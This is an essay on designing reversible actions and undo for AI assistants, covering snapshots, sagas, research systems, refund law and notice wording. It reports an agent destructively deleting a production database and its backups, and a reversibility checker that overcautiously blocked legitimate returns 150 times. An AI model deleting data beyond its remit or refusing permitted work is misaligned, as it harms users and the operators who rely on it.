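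In one test, however, backups barely reduced how often an assistant had to ask for approval. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two sets of test tasks. Under the rules, the agent would have had to ask 1,904 times in 1,209 ordinary runs. When they simulated saving a copy of a private file before the agent added text to it, the total fell by just one. More than 90 percent of these runs were customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop or a phone company, where agents have few private files to edit. An assistant that mostly handles email or edits text might benefit more.

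MCP tools can already carry hints about whether they are read-only or destructive, but these hints don't cover how to restore anything, who may do it or for how long. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints for 481 tools into their own classes, 118 tools got a different class from the one in the registry. The hints have no equivalent of R2. *L3M* takes a stricter approach. Its software works out how reversible a tool is from the kinds of effect the tool can have. A developer may declare a tool less reversible than that, but the software won't start if the developer declares it more reversible.

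### Later work

The three conditions leave out a common problem. People keep working between the assistant's action and the undo, and a careless undo can destroy that work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files edited by an agent. In some tests, somebody else then edited the file before the undo.

The study compared three ways to reverse the agent's edit. The first restored a snapshot, a copy of the whole file saved before the edit. The second restored the snapshot only if nobody had changed the file since the edit. The third, a three-way merge, used the snapshot to tell the agent's changes from later ones and removed only the agent's.

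| After the agent's edit | Whole snapshot | Snapshot only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit |
| Somebody edits another paragraph | Removes the agent's edit and the later work | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later work |
| Somebody edits the same line | Removes the agent's edit and the later work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

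Each result held for all four versions of the test file. The versions differed only in their characters and line endings, so the experiment shows how the methods behave but doesn't measure how often users lose later work in practice. The edits also came one after another, so the experiment didn't test an undo that runs while someone is typing, which would be harder to handle.

Leaving the file alone is safe, but the agent's edit remains, and the user has to sort out by hand which words to keep. A choice that was easy to reverse in the morning may therefore be tedious to reverse by late afternoon, even though the saved copy is intact and the user has the necessary permissions.

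Checking that an undo restored the original state isn't enough, because the undo may also have destroyed later changes. In one database test, an agent created a table and somebody then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly the state it was in before the agent acted, but also destroyed the new row.

In another database test, undo worked better because it restored a row's old value only if nobody had changed that row since. It removed the agent's change when somebody had edited a different row, and did nothing when somebody had edited the same one. An assistant could apply the same rule to a mailbox by returning a message to the inbox only if the user hasn't moved it since. Restoring a snapshot of the whole mailbox would lose any mail that had arrived since the snapshot.

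Later work can also depend on the calendar event for the call with Dana. The user might add an agenda, and Dana might accept the invitation. If the assistant then deletes the event, the agenda is deleted too. Google lets the user restore the event from the trash, but the guests have to respond again, and somebody else may have booked the room.

### When undo restores only part of the state

Some undo commands don't restore everything, even when nobody has done any later work. Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, records changes in units called commits. Waghmare and Sufi labeled its commit tool R1 because a standard command, the soft reset, undoes the latest commit. In an ordinary case, the command restored everything they measured. But when the agent had committed during a merge, which combines two lines of work, the command restored the files and lost Git's record that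 a merge was in progress. A programmer who looked only at the files would see nothing wrong. Another recovery method might have worked, but the R1 label depended on this one.

An assistant tidying its user's windows could easily close a tab that contains a half-written draft. In the first of the browser tests, reopening such a tab in Chromium or Firefox restored text typed into a plain text box, but in Safari the box came back empty. All three browsers lost text typed into a rich editor, which allows formatting. If the page had saved the draft locally after every change, all three restored it in full.

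These tests used simple local pages and ran the browsers in different ways, so the setup may explain some of the difference between Safari and the others. They also didn't cover sites that save drafts on a server, as many mail services do. Still, the results of closing a tab and reopening it ranged from a complete recovery to an empty box. An assistant therefore can't assume that closing a tab is safe just because the browser has a "reopen closed tab" command.

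Reversibility is hard to measure in advance because it can depend on circumstances as well as tools. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines a "reversibility ratio" between 0 and 1 for a whole task. The ratio depends on which tools the agent has, so the agent can know it before starting, which would be useful for planning. But whether a Git commit can be fully undone depends on whether a merge is in progress, and whether a file edit can be undone cleanly depends on who edits the file next. A ratio calculated from the tools alone is therefore better read as an upper limit.

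### Undoing the last step and undoing an earlier one

In another of the Git tests, a contributor added a commit after the agent's, and then the agent ran its usual undo command. The command was written to undo the latest commit, so it undid the contributor's and left the agent's in place.

Most software undoes the latest step well. *Alas I am Undone* (Dix, Mancini and Levialdi, 1996) describes how Word 6 kept one list of up to 100 past commands and another of commands the user had just undone. Each undo moved a command from the first list to the second, and each redo moved one back. The design resembles a 1984 model of user recovery by Archer, Conway and Schneider, who called the list of commands waiting for redo the "pending script". To undo a mistake made 20 steps back, the user has to undo the 19 good steps after it first.

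An assistant's user will often want selective undo, which removes one earlier step and keeps the later ones. For example, the assistant may have archived the newsletters, booked the call and sorted some receipts before the user notices a missing newsletter. *Baseline* (2025), which describes a database system with built-in version control, defines the goal as the result that would have followed if that one step had never occurred and all the later steps still had.

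Whether this is possible depends on how the steps relate to each other. Dix, in *Moving Between Contexts*, discusses a model that he developed with Gregory Abowd for documents with several editors. Let *a* be the step to undo, *b* a later step and *s* the state before both. Write doit(*a*, *s*) for the state that results from doing *a* in *s*. The program can safely undo *a* alone if the order of the steps makes no difference:

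doit(*b*, doit(*a*, *s*)) = doit(*a*, doit(*b*, *s*))

If swapping two actions wouldn't change the result, the program can undo the earlier one in the ordinary way, as if it had come last. It can swap archiving a newsletter with booking a call, because neither affects the other. It can't swap booking a call with later moving it to Friday, because the user can't move a call before it exists. Dix's rules for a drawing program likewise don't allow the program to swap the creation of a shape with a later change to that shape.

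In text, even unrelated edits can interfere. Suppose an assistant adds a 100-character sentence at the top of a memo, and the user then corrects a word that begins at character 250. Removing the assistant's sentence moves that word to character 150, so a program that then repeated the correction at character 250 would damage a different word. Dix solves this by translating each step as the program moves it, so that the correction still applies to the word the user meant. Some pairs of steps have no sensible translation, and the user then has to decide what should remain.

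Dix points out that the problem also comes up outside shared documents, whenever one person does two things and then realizes that the first was wrong. An assistant makes this more likely because it may take dozens of steps before the user looks at any of them.

What the user thinks of as one step may also differ from what the program records as one. *Dealing with Undo* gives the example of somebody who types a word, scrolls down and then asks for undo. Scrolling was the person's last action, but it didn't change the document, and typing did. Similarly, a user who tells an assistant to "undo that" could mean one message, the whole batch of 400 or everything since breakfast. This is a reason to accept the conclusion of *Giving undo attention* (Abowd and Dix, 1992) that designers should treat undo as a user's intention to support rather than a command to implement. For example, a user who wants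 to undo the Thursday call may want it moved to Friday rather than cancelled.

### What the user needs

Even an undo feature that works perfectly helps only if the user uses it in time. To do that, the user has to notice the choice, find a way to reverse it, and think it worth the trouble.

**The user must notice the mistake in time.** Dix and colleagues describe early versions of Word that could undo only the last typed character. Somebody who accidentally typed over a selected passage had usually pressed several more keys before noticing, so they could no longer undo the mistake. The user's deadline is the end of the undo window (the time during which undo still works) or the moment the mistake does its harm, whichever comes first. In the airline message example, the harm happens when the flight departs.

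The user needs to be able to find the undo control, and the control should make clear what it will restore. Google Calendar lets users restore deleted events only on a computer, and each calendar has its own trash. A user who reads the assistant's notice on a phone can't restore an event there. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes an interface that previews which steps an undo will reverse and marks the effects that it can't. For the email errand, a button labeled "Undo" could suggest that it reverses more than it does, whereas "Cancel the call and notify Dana" describes what will happen.

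**An undo that costs less than living with the choice.** If ten o'clock is slightly too early for the user, keeping the call may cost them a few minutes of sleep. Moving it means finding another time, writing to Dana and perhaps apologizing, so most people would keep it. The user could reverse the choice but has no good reason to. Batches raise the cost further. An assistant that misfiles four messages out of 400 and offers only to restore the whole batch leaves the user with 396 promotions to archive again. (Whether a choice that the user leaves in place is one the user wanted is a separate question.)

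**The undo window must be long enough.** It has to cover the delay before the assistant reports the choice, the time until the user reads the report and sees the problem, and the time needed to fix it. Suppose the trash keeps deleted messages for 30 days and the assistant reports deletions in a monthly digest, which lists many small choices together. A message deleted on October 1 leaves the trash on October 31, so a user who learns of the deletion from a digest sent on November 1 is a day too late to restore it. A weekly digest leaves at least 23 days, which is enough for most people but not for somebody on a month's leave.

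Undo that nearly always works creates its own risk. Dix and colleagues argue that people who can rely on undo experiment more and take less care, so they make more mistakes, including some that undo can't reverse. In Word 5.1, for example, undo stopped working if the user switched to the outline view after a mistake, which few users would have expected. They support the argument with examples, not measurements of how careful people were, but it applies well to assistants. A user who has reversed 50 small choices without trouble may skim the notice about the one that can't be reversed.

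### A checklist for a reversible default

The table applies these conditions to three choices from the email errand, assuming the assistant keeps a list of the messages it moves and reports its choices the same day.

| Question | Archive the sale notices | Delete the sale notices | Invite Dana for Thursday at ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a full record of the earlier state? | Yes | Yes, for 30 days | Yes, for the user's calendar |
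| Can the user restore it without help? | Yes | Yes, for 30 days | Only in the user's calendar |
| Is everyone else unaffected? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Will later work survive an undo? | Yes, if the assistant skips messages the user has since moved | Yes, with the same precaution | Not an agenda added to the event |
| Can the user undo this choice by itself? | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless other plans now depend on it |
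| Will the user notice a mistake in time? | Probably, but perhaps not an urgent message filed by mistake | Less likely, since the trash is a place few people look | Probably, since the call is in the calendar |
| Does undoing cost less than living with the choice? | Yes | Yes, while the message is in the trash | Often not |
| Does the undo window outlast the notice? | Yes | Usually | No, Dana may see the invitation first |

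Archiving is the better default for the sale notices, and the assistant can address its one weak point by leaving anything from an airline, a bank or a doctor in the inbox, which adds a little clutter. Dana's invitation is harder to reverse, because she will remember it even if the assistant withdraws it. The assistant can instead put a private hold on Thursday at ten, tell the user, and send the invitation an hour later. Until the invitation goes out, the choice of time affects only the user's own calendar, and the user can undo it completely.

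## How is undo built, and where does it fail?

The hour's delay before Dana's invitation is one way to provide undo. Software can also save a copy of the earlier state, prepare a change without applying it yet, or take a second action to compensate for the first. Each method fails in some cases, so an assistant with access to a mailbox, a calendar and a credit card needs several of them.

### Snapshots

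Coding assistants rely heavily on snapshots. Before the assistant edits a file, the tool saves a copy. If the user dislikes the result, they pick an earlier point in the session, and the tool restores the saved copies. Anthropic added this feature, called "checkpoints", to Claude Code in September 2025. A user can rewind the code, the conversation or both.

A snapshot can restore only what the tool copied. When checkpoints launched, Anthropic warned in its documentation that they cover edits Claude makes with its own editing tools but miss changes it makes by running shell commands. Suppose the assistant edits three files and then runs a command that deletes a fourth. Rewinding restores the three edited files but not the deleted one, and a user who doesn't know about the gap may assume that everything is back.

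In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that records every change to the files in an agent's working folder, however the agent made it. Rewinding reverts changed files, restores deleted ones and removes new ones. It can't reverse anything outside the folder, such as a network request or a change in another company's service.

An assistant may also lack the access it needs to take a snapshot. It can't copy the whole state of Gmail, for instance, because Google runs the system. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for letting language models act before anybody checks the action, suggests that the assistant save its own copy of an email before deleting it. The assistant then has to store that copy safely, which is a new responsibility if the email is private.

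Snapshots are also useless if the action that destroys the data destroys them too. In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes car-rental software, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database with a single request to its hosting provider, Railway. Railway kept the backups in the same storage volume as the database, so the request deleted both. By Crane's account, the newest backup he had elsewhere was three months old. Railway later recovered the data, but PocketOS couldn't have done that by itself.

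An experiment in *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) had a similar result on a smaller scale. One system kept its recovery log inside the same running program as the agent, and it lost every affected session when a fault hit that program. A backup should therefore be kept where the assistant doesn't have permission to delete it.

### Delayed execution

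Gmail's Undo Send works by delaying a message, not by recalling it after it has been sent. When the user clicks "Send", Gmail waits 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, depending on the user's settings. If the user clicks "Undo" in that time, the message goes back to being a draft and the recipient never knows about it. If the user doesn't, Gmail sends the message and the option disappears.

A thirty-second delay is enough for someone who spots a wrong address just after clicking, but it does little for a user who gave the task to an assistant and went to lunch. An assistant can wait longer, such as an hour before sending Dana's invitation, but Dana may accept another meeting for Thursday at ten in the meantime. The assistant also has to notify the user at the start of the wait, while the user can still cancel.

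Undo Send is a feature of Gmail's own apps, so an assistant that sends mail through Gmail's API shouldn't count on the same delay and may have to build its own.

### Staging

With staging, the assistant prepares a complete change in a place where it has no effect, and somebody applies it later. An email draft is the simplest example. Programmers use branches, which are separate lines of work in Git that don't change the main version until somebody merges them.

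Databases offer a strong form of staging because the database itself guarantees that a rollback works. In one of GoEX's two modes, the program makes a change inside a database transaction and leaves the transaction open until the user accepts the change or rolls it back. Patil and colleagues note that other people may have to wait until the transaction closes, so this mode suits a quick review better than one later in the day.

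Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop knowledge base updates*, a tutorial for developers, combines staging with a way to reverse the change afterwards. An agent writes a short program that searches a company's knowledge base and saves a new document if it finds nothing on the subject. The search runs immediately, but the save waits for a person's approval. Once the person approves, the program continues without repeating the search. If the document turns out to be wrong, a function the developer wrote deletes it.

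Staged work can go out of date while it waits for approval. If a colleague adds the missing document in the meantime, Cloudflare's program still relies on its earlier search and saves a second document.

Staging also depends on the user coming back, since a draft that nobody sends leaves the errand unfinished. In that respect it is closer to asking than to act-then-disclose, although the user judges a finished result instead of answering a question. Patil and colleagues argue that people usually find results easier to judge than proposed actions, especially when the action is code. They concede that this isn't always so. For an audit report, it may be better to check how the work was done.

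### Compensation

Some actions take effect immediately in other people's systems, where the assistant can't copy, hold or draft anything. It can then undo an action only by compensation, which means taking another action to counteract the first. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the classic method in their database paper *Sagas* (1987). A long transaction can keep other users waiting for the data it has locked, so Garcia-Molina and Salem split it into a series of short transactions, T1 to Tn, that each take effect at once. Each short transaction has a compensating transaction, C1 to Cn. If one fails, the system runs the compensating transactions for the completed steps in reverse order.

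Suppose the call with Dana becomes a meeting in a rented room. The assistant creates a calendar event (T1), emails Dana an invitation (T2), books the room (T3) and charges the user's card $60 (T4). The user then decides against the meeting, and the room has a $10 cancellation fee. The whole sequence is:

T1, T2, T3, T4, C4, C3, C2, C1

| Original step | Compensation, in the order it runs | What remains afterwards |
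|---|---|---|
| T4: charge the card $60 | C4: refund $50 | The $10 fee, and two entries on the card statement |
| T3: book the room | C3: cancel the booking | A record at the room company, and perhaps a customer who booked elsewhere because the room was taken |
| T2: email Dana an invitation | C2: email Dana that the meeting is off | Two emails, and anything Dana did after reading the first |
| T1: create the event | C1: delete the event | A deleted event in the trash for 30 days |

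Even though all four compensations worked, the user is still out $10 and Dana may have given up another meeting. The reverse order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If the event contains Dana's address and the room's booking number, an assistant that deletes the event first may lose the information it needs to undo the other steps.

The order of the original steps also matters. If the card payment fails, the assistant runs C3, C2 and C1, and Dana gets two emails about a meeting that never had a room. It would be better to send the invitation last, after the payment has gone through, so that Dana gets no emails if the payment fails.

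Compensation can also disturb people who had no complaint about the original action. When a user deletes an event with guests, Google Calendar offers to send them a cancellation email. If the assistant sends it, Dana gets another message. If it doesn't, the event disappears from Dana's calendar without explanation, and Dana may still turn up because of the first email. An assistant that invites 12 people and then undoes the choice has to email all 12 again or leave some of them confused.

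*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of language-model agents. In its travel-booking example, the flight falls through but the hotel reservation stays active because no agent connects the two. The system records what each agent did, how to compensate for it and which steps depend on which others. When something fails, it uses these dependencies to choose which compensations to run. With these records, if the user dislikes only the rented room, the assistant can cancel it and get the payment refunded but keep the event. It also has to write to Dana, because the invitation names the room.

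Chang and Geng describe a successful recovery as "a coherently compensated return to the original state". For most errands outside a database, that overstates what recovery achieves. The records may agree with each other again, but the table's last column shows how much of the original action's effect can remain.

An assistant also has to know which steps took effect before it can compensate for them. The room company might charge the card, but the confirmation might get lost, leaving the assistant with only an error message. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this fault on 12 simulated business tasks, running each task in pairs, once normally and once with the confirmation missing. The agents succeeded in 83.5 percent of the normal runs. In only 46.7 percent of those cases, they also succeeded when the confirmation was missing. In 53 percent of trials, agents that simply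 tried again repeated an action that had already worked, which for a payment means charging the customer twice.

An idempotency key, a unique label on a request that lets the receiving service recognize a repeat and ignore it, can prevent this. In the three tasks whose services supported these keys, agents with keys recovered every time. Most of the other services didn't support them, so adding keys reduced duplicates across all tasks only to 45 percent. Sah and colleagues couldn't establish that keys improved recovery overall. Their main study used two small open models, but they report a similar gap between normal performance and recovery in commercial ones. They also list faults that occur during a compensation, such as a refund whose confirmation gets lost, but don't report tests of them.

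### Working out the way back before acting

Sagas require a compensation for every step, but an assistant with hundreds of tools will often need to take an action for which no developer has written one. GoEX's other mode has the language model write the reverse action. The program then records whether the reversal worked, so that it can reuse the successful ones. Patil and colleagues admit that a reversal isn't guaranteed to work the first time. Developers who need a guarantee can restrict the model to pairs of actions and reversals they have already approved.

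Even an obvious way to reverse an action can go wrong. For example, the command to delete a sent Slack message may also take the number of messages to delete, and the wrong number would remove other people's messages. For files and databases, GoEX can first test the action and its reversal in an isolated copy. But copying a large database takes a lot of resources, so the language model generates a small imitation for the test. If the model is wrong about the real database, the same error can affect the action, the reversal and the test.

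When an action can't be undone, GoEX tries to limit the possible damage by giving the model access only to the services it needs. It identifies those services crudely, by looking for their names in the user's request. Patil and colleagues built the software but report no figures on how often its undo works.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, derive a recovery sequence before the agent acts, so that a person can inspect it. An expert first records which tool reverses or compensates for which, and how completely. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse it and scores each step between 0 and 1. An exact reversal gets the expert's confidence in it, *w*. A compensation gets *w* × (1 − *loss*), where *loss* is a rating of what it fails to recover. A change that nothing can reverse, or an effect on the outside world, gets 0. The score for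 the whole sequence is the lowest score of any step:

score(sequence) = min(score(step 1), …, score(step *n*))

In the rented-room example, with invented ratings, deleting the event might score 1.0, refunding the card 0.95 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.855, and cancelling the room 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81. The email to Dana scores 0, so the whole plan scores 0. In the experiments POLAR blocked anything below 0.80, so it would block this plan. Without the email, the plan would score 0.81 and just pass. Someone reading the sequence can see that the email is the obstacle, which they couldn't learn from a plain refusal.

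Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two strongest did worse. Most models did worse on the shop tasks.

The recovery sequences may not have caused even the airline gains. In one variant, POLAR accepted only exact reversals, and the airline's tools had none, so it refused nearly every change. The model Kang and colleagues used for this test gained about as much from near-total refusal (0.087) as from the full system (0.080). POLAR also never ran the sequences it derived, and Kang and colleagues describe each one as a hypothesis about recovery, not proof that it would work.

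In the shop, POLAR often stopped agents from returning or exchanging goods. It blocked one model's attempts to return delivered items 150 times. A return undoes a purchase, but POLAR blocked returns because they had outside effects that couldn't be reversed. An assistant limited to reversible actions may therefore be unable to undo its own mistakes, since the undo can itself be irreversible. The rule needs an exception for reversals the user has asked for.

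### Rollback for the agent and undo for the user

Much recent research on rollback aims to help an agent finish a task after making a mistake. For example, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *STRATUS*, a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud services. The system saves a checkpoint before each attempted repair, and an undo agent keeps a list of the actions taken. If the attempt makes the fault worse, the undo agent reverses those actions so that the other agents can try something else. Chen and colleagues report that STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two sets of test problems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, describes production use of four other agent systems for cloud operations but only test results for STRATUS.

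In AgentRewind, Zhuang and colleagues gave agents 82 engineering tasks, each with several requirements. When an agent submitted its work, an automatic checker reported the first requirement the work failed. With GPT-5.4, an agent that could only keep working forward completed 62.2 percent of the tasks, and one that could rewind completed 87.8 percent. The researchers also took 50 failed runs and continued each one both ways. Working forward rescued 8 percent and rewinding rescued 30 percent.

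One task shows why restoring a state can be better than repairing it. An agent had to fix an astronomy library and build a catalog without changing six deliberately faulty test files. It ran the catalog program with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six. An agent that tried to repair the damage made new faulty files, but they didn't match the originals. An agent that started over got the originals back but lost its fixes to the library. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the catalog program, kept its fixes and completed the task.

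Partial rollback may be worse than none. When Zhuang and colleagues rewound the agent's record of the session but not the files, the success rate fell to 43.9 percent, compared with 62.2 percent for an agent that never rewound. The agent was working from a history that no longer matched the files. A checkpoint that misses changes from shell commands could cause the same problem.

The agent also needs to remember something from the failed attempt, or it may repeat that attempt. Without such a memory, AgentRewind's success rate was 51.2 percent. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) separates lessons that remain true after a rollback from claims about a state that no longer exists. This method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points. After an undo, a personal assistant should keep "Dana prefers afternoons" but delete "the call is on Thursday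 at ten," which is no longer true.

These results don't show that a user could undo an assistant's choices. The agent decides when an attempt has failed, chooses how far back to go and discards everything after that point. A user who dislikes the time of the call needs selective undo, which would reverse that choice and leave the mailbox sorted. Users also rarely have an automatic checker to find mistakes, and they may object to a choice that would have passed every test.

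Rewinding can cause trouble outside the agent's own files. Suppose an agent emails Dana, gets stuck and rewinds to a point before the email. Rewinding restores the files but doesn't unsend the email. The new attempt may send another one unless the agent's memory of the failed attempt mentions the first.

Both kinds of rollback are rare in research on agents that keep information between sessions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on such agents. Only 27 offered any rollback mechanism, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The 27 include systems that only correct a stored fact and systems that compensate for a half-finished task. Fewer still can undo an outside effect such as a payment, which is the kind of rollback Ding and colleagues think matters most. They describe their collection as a map of the field, not a complete count, and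 many of the works concern memory rather than action. The figure therefore reflects what researchers have studied more than how many commercial assistants have an undo button.

### Purchases

An assistant can try to undo a purchase by asking for the money back, but whether the user gets it depends on the seller, the card issuer or the law.

Sellers often charge upfront for the option to undo a purchase. Suppose a hotel room costs $180 with no refund or $200 with free cancellation. If the chance that the user cancels is *q*, the refundable room costs $200 × (1 − *q*) on average, which is less than $180 when *q* is above 10 percent. An assistant that always picks the lowest price gives up the option to cancel for a refund to save $20. Even with the refundable room, the user can cancel for free only until a deadline.

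Under the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive, someone who buys online can generally undo the purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, and the seller can't refuse. The period runs from delivery for goods and from the agreement for services. The seller must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, but the buyer usually pays to send the goods back.

Since June 19, 2026, a newer directive has also required sellers to offer a withdrawal function on the website or app where the consumer made the contract. The function must have a clear label, such as "withdraw from contract here", and stay available throughout the withdrawal period. The consumer confirms the withdrawal in a second step, and the seller must then send an acknowledgment with the date and time. This should make it easier for an assistant to reverse a purchase on the user's instructions, although the directive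 doesn't require an interface designed for software.

The exceptions cover many of the things people might ask an assistant to buy. Buyers have no right of withdrawal for hotel rooms, car rental, catering or leisure activities booked for a particular date, and passenger transport such as flights is largely outside these rules. They also can't withdraw from purchases of custom-made goods or food that spoils quickly, and they lose the right for sealed hygiene products once they open them. The right covers only consumers, so it wouldn't help a user who rented the room for a business meeting with Dana.

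A buyer of digital content can lose the right to cancel the purchase by agreeing to an immediate download and acknowledging that this forfeits the right. An assistant that ticks the consent box to finish faster removes the user's option to undo the purchase before the user knows that option exists.

US law gives buyers no general right to return an online purchase, so the seller's policy matters more. The Fair Credit Billing Act lets credit-card holders dispute billing errors, such as a wrong amount or goods that never arrived, but not purchases they simply regret. They must write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the error. A user who gave an assistant the card and told it to shop may also find it hard to argue that the purchase was unauthorized, even if the assistant picked the wrong thing.

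Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by every US state except New York, automated systems can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The act also lets individuals undo the effect of some mistakes. If someone orders 11 chairs instead of one from a seller's automated system that gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error, they can cancel the effect of the order. They must tell the seller promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the chairs and not have benefited from them.

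That rule covers a person's mistake in dealing with someone else's electronic agent. If the user's own assistant orders the 11 chairs, the rule doesn't clearly apply, and the user must rely on the contract and the general law of mistake. A confirmation page would normally count as a chance to correct the error, so the rule is unlikely to help if the assistant clicked through one. The assistant should compare the quantity and price on that page with what the user asked for, because this may be the last chance to undo the order at no cost.

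## What should the assistant report, and when?

An undo option helps users only if they know there is something to undo. Microsoft's *Pattern 9C*, design guidance for software that automatically changes a user's input, requires the software to tell the user when it has made a change and to provide a way to reverse it.

Microsoft also lists common ways to get this wrong. Users may not realize they can correct the system, may not know how, or may be unable to tell which output their correction applies to. The last problem is worse for an assistant than for a spelling corrector, because one errand can involve several choices. If a single message reports both the call with Dana and the archived email, an "Undo" button below it could refer to either.

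A notice about an assistant's choice should therefore include more than Microsoft's minimum. It should state the choice, the assumption behind it, what else the choice affected, and how and by when the user can reverse it.

### A bad notice and a good one

Suppose the assistant finishes the email errand at 2:15 in the afternoon. It has archived 400 messages and put a private hold on Thursday at ten, and it will send Dana's invitation in an hour. A bad notice might read:

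> All done! I've tidied your inbox and set up your call with Dana. Let me know if you'd like any changes.

A good one might read:

> **Your call with Dana is on Thursday from 10:00 to 10:30. Her invitation goes out at 3:15 today.**
> You were both free at five times this week, and I chose the earliest. Dana can't see the booking yet. After 3:15, changing the time means writing to her.
> Buttons: "Pick another time", "Cancel the call"
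>
> **I archived 400 promotional emails and deleted none.**
> I counted shops' sale notices as promotional. Newsletters, receipts and anything from an airline, bank or doctor are still in your inbox. The 12 emails I was least sure about are at the top of the list. You can move emails back at any time.
> Buttons: "See the list", "Move all 400 back to the inbox"

The bad notice reports that the work is finished but leaves out every choice the assistant made. "Tidied" could mean archived, deleted or sorted into folders, and the user would have to open the calendar to find out when the call is. The words "deleted none" matter in the good notice because the user's phrase, "clear out", could have meant deletion.

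If the assistant states the assumption behind a choice, the user can correct future choices as well as the current one. For example, a user who learns that the assistant picked Thursday at ten because it was the earliest free time can ask for later slots in future. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to handle unclear requests with "a safe guess" where possible, "stating assumptions" and asking questions as appropriate.

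Yocco, in *Designing For Agentic AI*, a guide for product designers, recommends explanations of the form "Because you said X, I did Y". That works well if the user did say X. Nobody told this assistant that earlier is better, so "I chose the earliest" is more accurate than a reason that credits the user with a preference. (Whether the stated reason is the real one is a separate question.)

The notice should also cover effects the user wouldn't think to look for. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for type labels in a short piece of code. In the approved reply, the assistant adds them, points out a possible bug that it left alone, and reports that it also changed a starting value from 0 to 0.0, which few users would notice on their own. For the same reason, an assistant that finds the airline's message about an earlier departure while sorting email should mention it, even though the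 user didn't ask about flights.

"Let me know if you'd like any changes" gives the user a way to reverse a choice, but they have to work out what changes are possible and then write a message. The buttons in the good notice are labeled with their results. Yocco's own sample notice is weaker on this point. In it, the assistant says it has rebooked a cancelled flight, explains why, and offers a button labeled "Undo this Action". The airline cancelled the original flight, so undoing the rebooking could leave the traveler with no flight. "Cancel this flight and choose another" would make the consequence clearer.

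Yocco rightly wants the interface to show when undo expires, with wording such as "Undo available for 15 minutes". A clock time such as "3:15 today" is safer, because a user who opens the message half an hour later can't tell from "15 minutes" whether the period has passed. The good notice also explains what changes at the deadline. The user can still move the call after 3:15, but doing so will involve Dana.

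Yocco also suggests that assistants show a confidence score, such as 95 percent. This is little help with a batch. An assistant that is 95 percent sure about each of 400 messages should expect about 20 mistakes, and the score doesn't show the user where they are. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, leaves open how users can pick out the most likely mistakes among an agent's many actions. Putting the 12 most doubtful messages first is a partial answer. It exposes mistakes the assistant was unsure about, but not those it made confidently, which could easily include the airline message that looks like a hotel advertisement.

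### How long a notice can be

The good notice is also much longer. Without the buttons, it has 97 words, and an adult reading at a typical 240 words per minute would need about 24 seconds to read them. The worked example allowed only 3 seconds for each notice, or 6 for the two choices here. At 12 seconds each, the average time for acting and telling rises from 10.2 seconds to 19.2, compared with 20 for asking. If the user reads a thorough notice in full, it therefore takes up nearly all the time the assistant saved by not asking.

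The bold lines solve most of this problem. They total 23 words and take about 6 seconds to read. They contain what a user most needs to catch a mistake: the time of the call, the number of messages, and the one deadline that is about to pass. The remaining text is for a user who wants to know more about something odd in those lines.

Designers can test whether a notice works. Yocco proposes a test for plans that an assistant shows before acting, in which researchers hide the plan, wait ten seconds and ask participants to list its steps. The same test would show whether people had taken in a notice, but people can remember "Thursday at ten" without realizing that it clashes with the school run. A stronger test would plant a mistake, such as a call at a time the participant had ruled out, and count how many participants reverse it before the deadline. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands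 tested permission prompts this way.

Such a test should also reproduce the conditions in which people usually read notices. Someone skimming notices on a phone between meetings will probably miss more mistakes than the participants in Zhou and colleagues' study, whose job was to check the agent's work.

### Two deadlines

Even a well-written notice can come too late. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead of finding the ingredients nearby, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

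Shavit and colleagues use this story to show how many parties could have prevented the loss. The developer could have made the model more reliable, and the company that deployed it could have required approval for purchases. The user could have withheld the authority to spend money, or the airline could have required a person's consent. A prompt notice would also have helped. If the airline gave full refunds for 24 hours, as US rules often require for direct bookings made at least a week before departure, a message that evening would have left the user time to cancel, but a weekly digest could have arrived six days after the deadline.

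A faster notice is still only the second-best remedy, because the user might be asleep or on another flight during those 24 hours. Shavit and colleagues argue that actions a user can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval, and an expensive ticket doesn't meet that standard. Yocco wants a preview before any financial transaction, whatever the amount. For purchases, then, after-the-fact notices better suit details within an order the user has already approved, such as an aisle seat or a delivery slot.

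The second deadline comes when later steps start to depend on the choice. In the worked example, ten dependent steps raised the time needed to undo a mistake from 30 seconds to 330. With the same error rate and the same share of errors noticed, a notice before those steps instead of after them saves an average of:

0.05 × 0.8 × (330 − 30) = 12 seconds

If the early notice interrupts the user and takes more than 12 extra seconds of their time, it would be better for the assistant to wait for the final summary. The time saved by an early notice also depends on the user reading it before the assistant carries on, and an assistant can finish ten steps in a minute.

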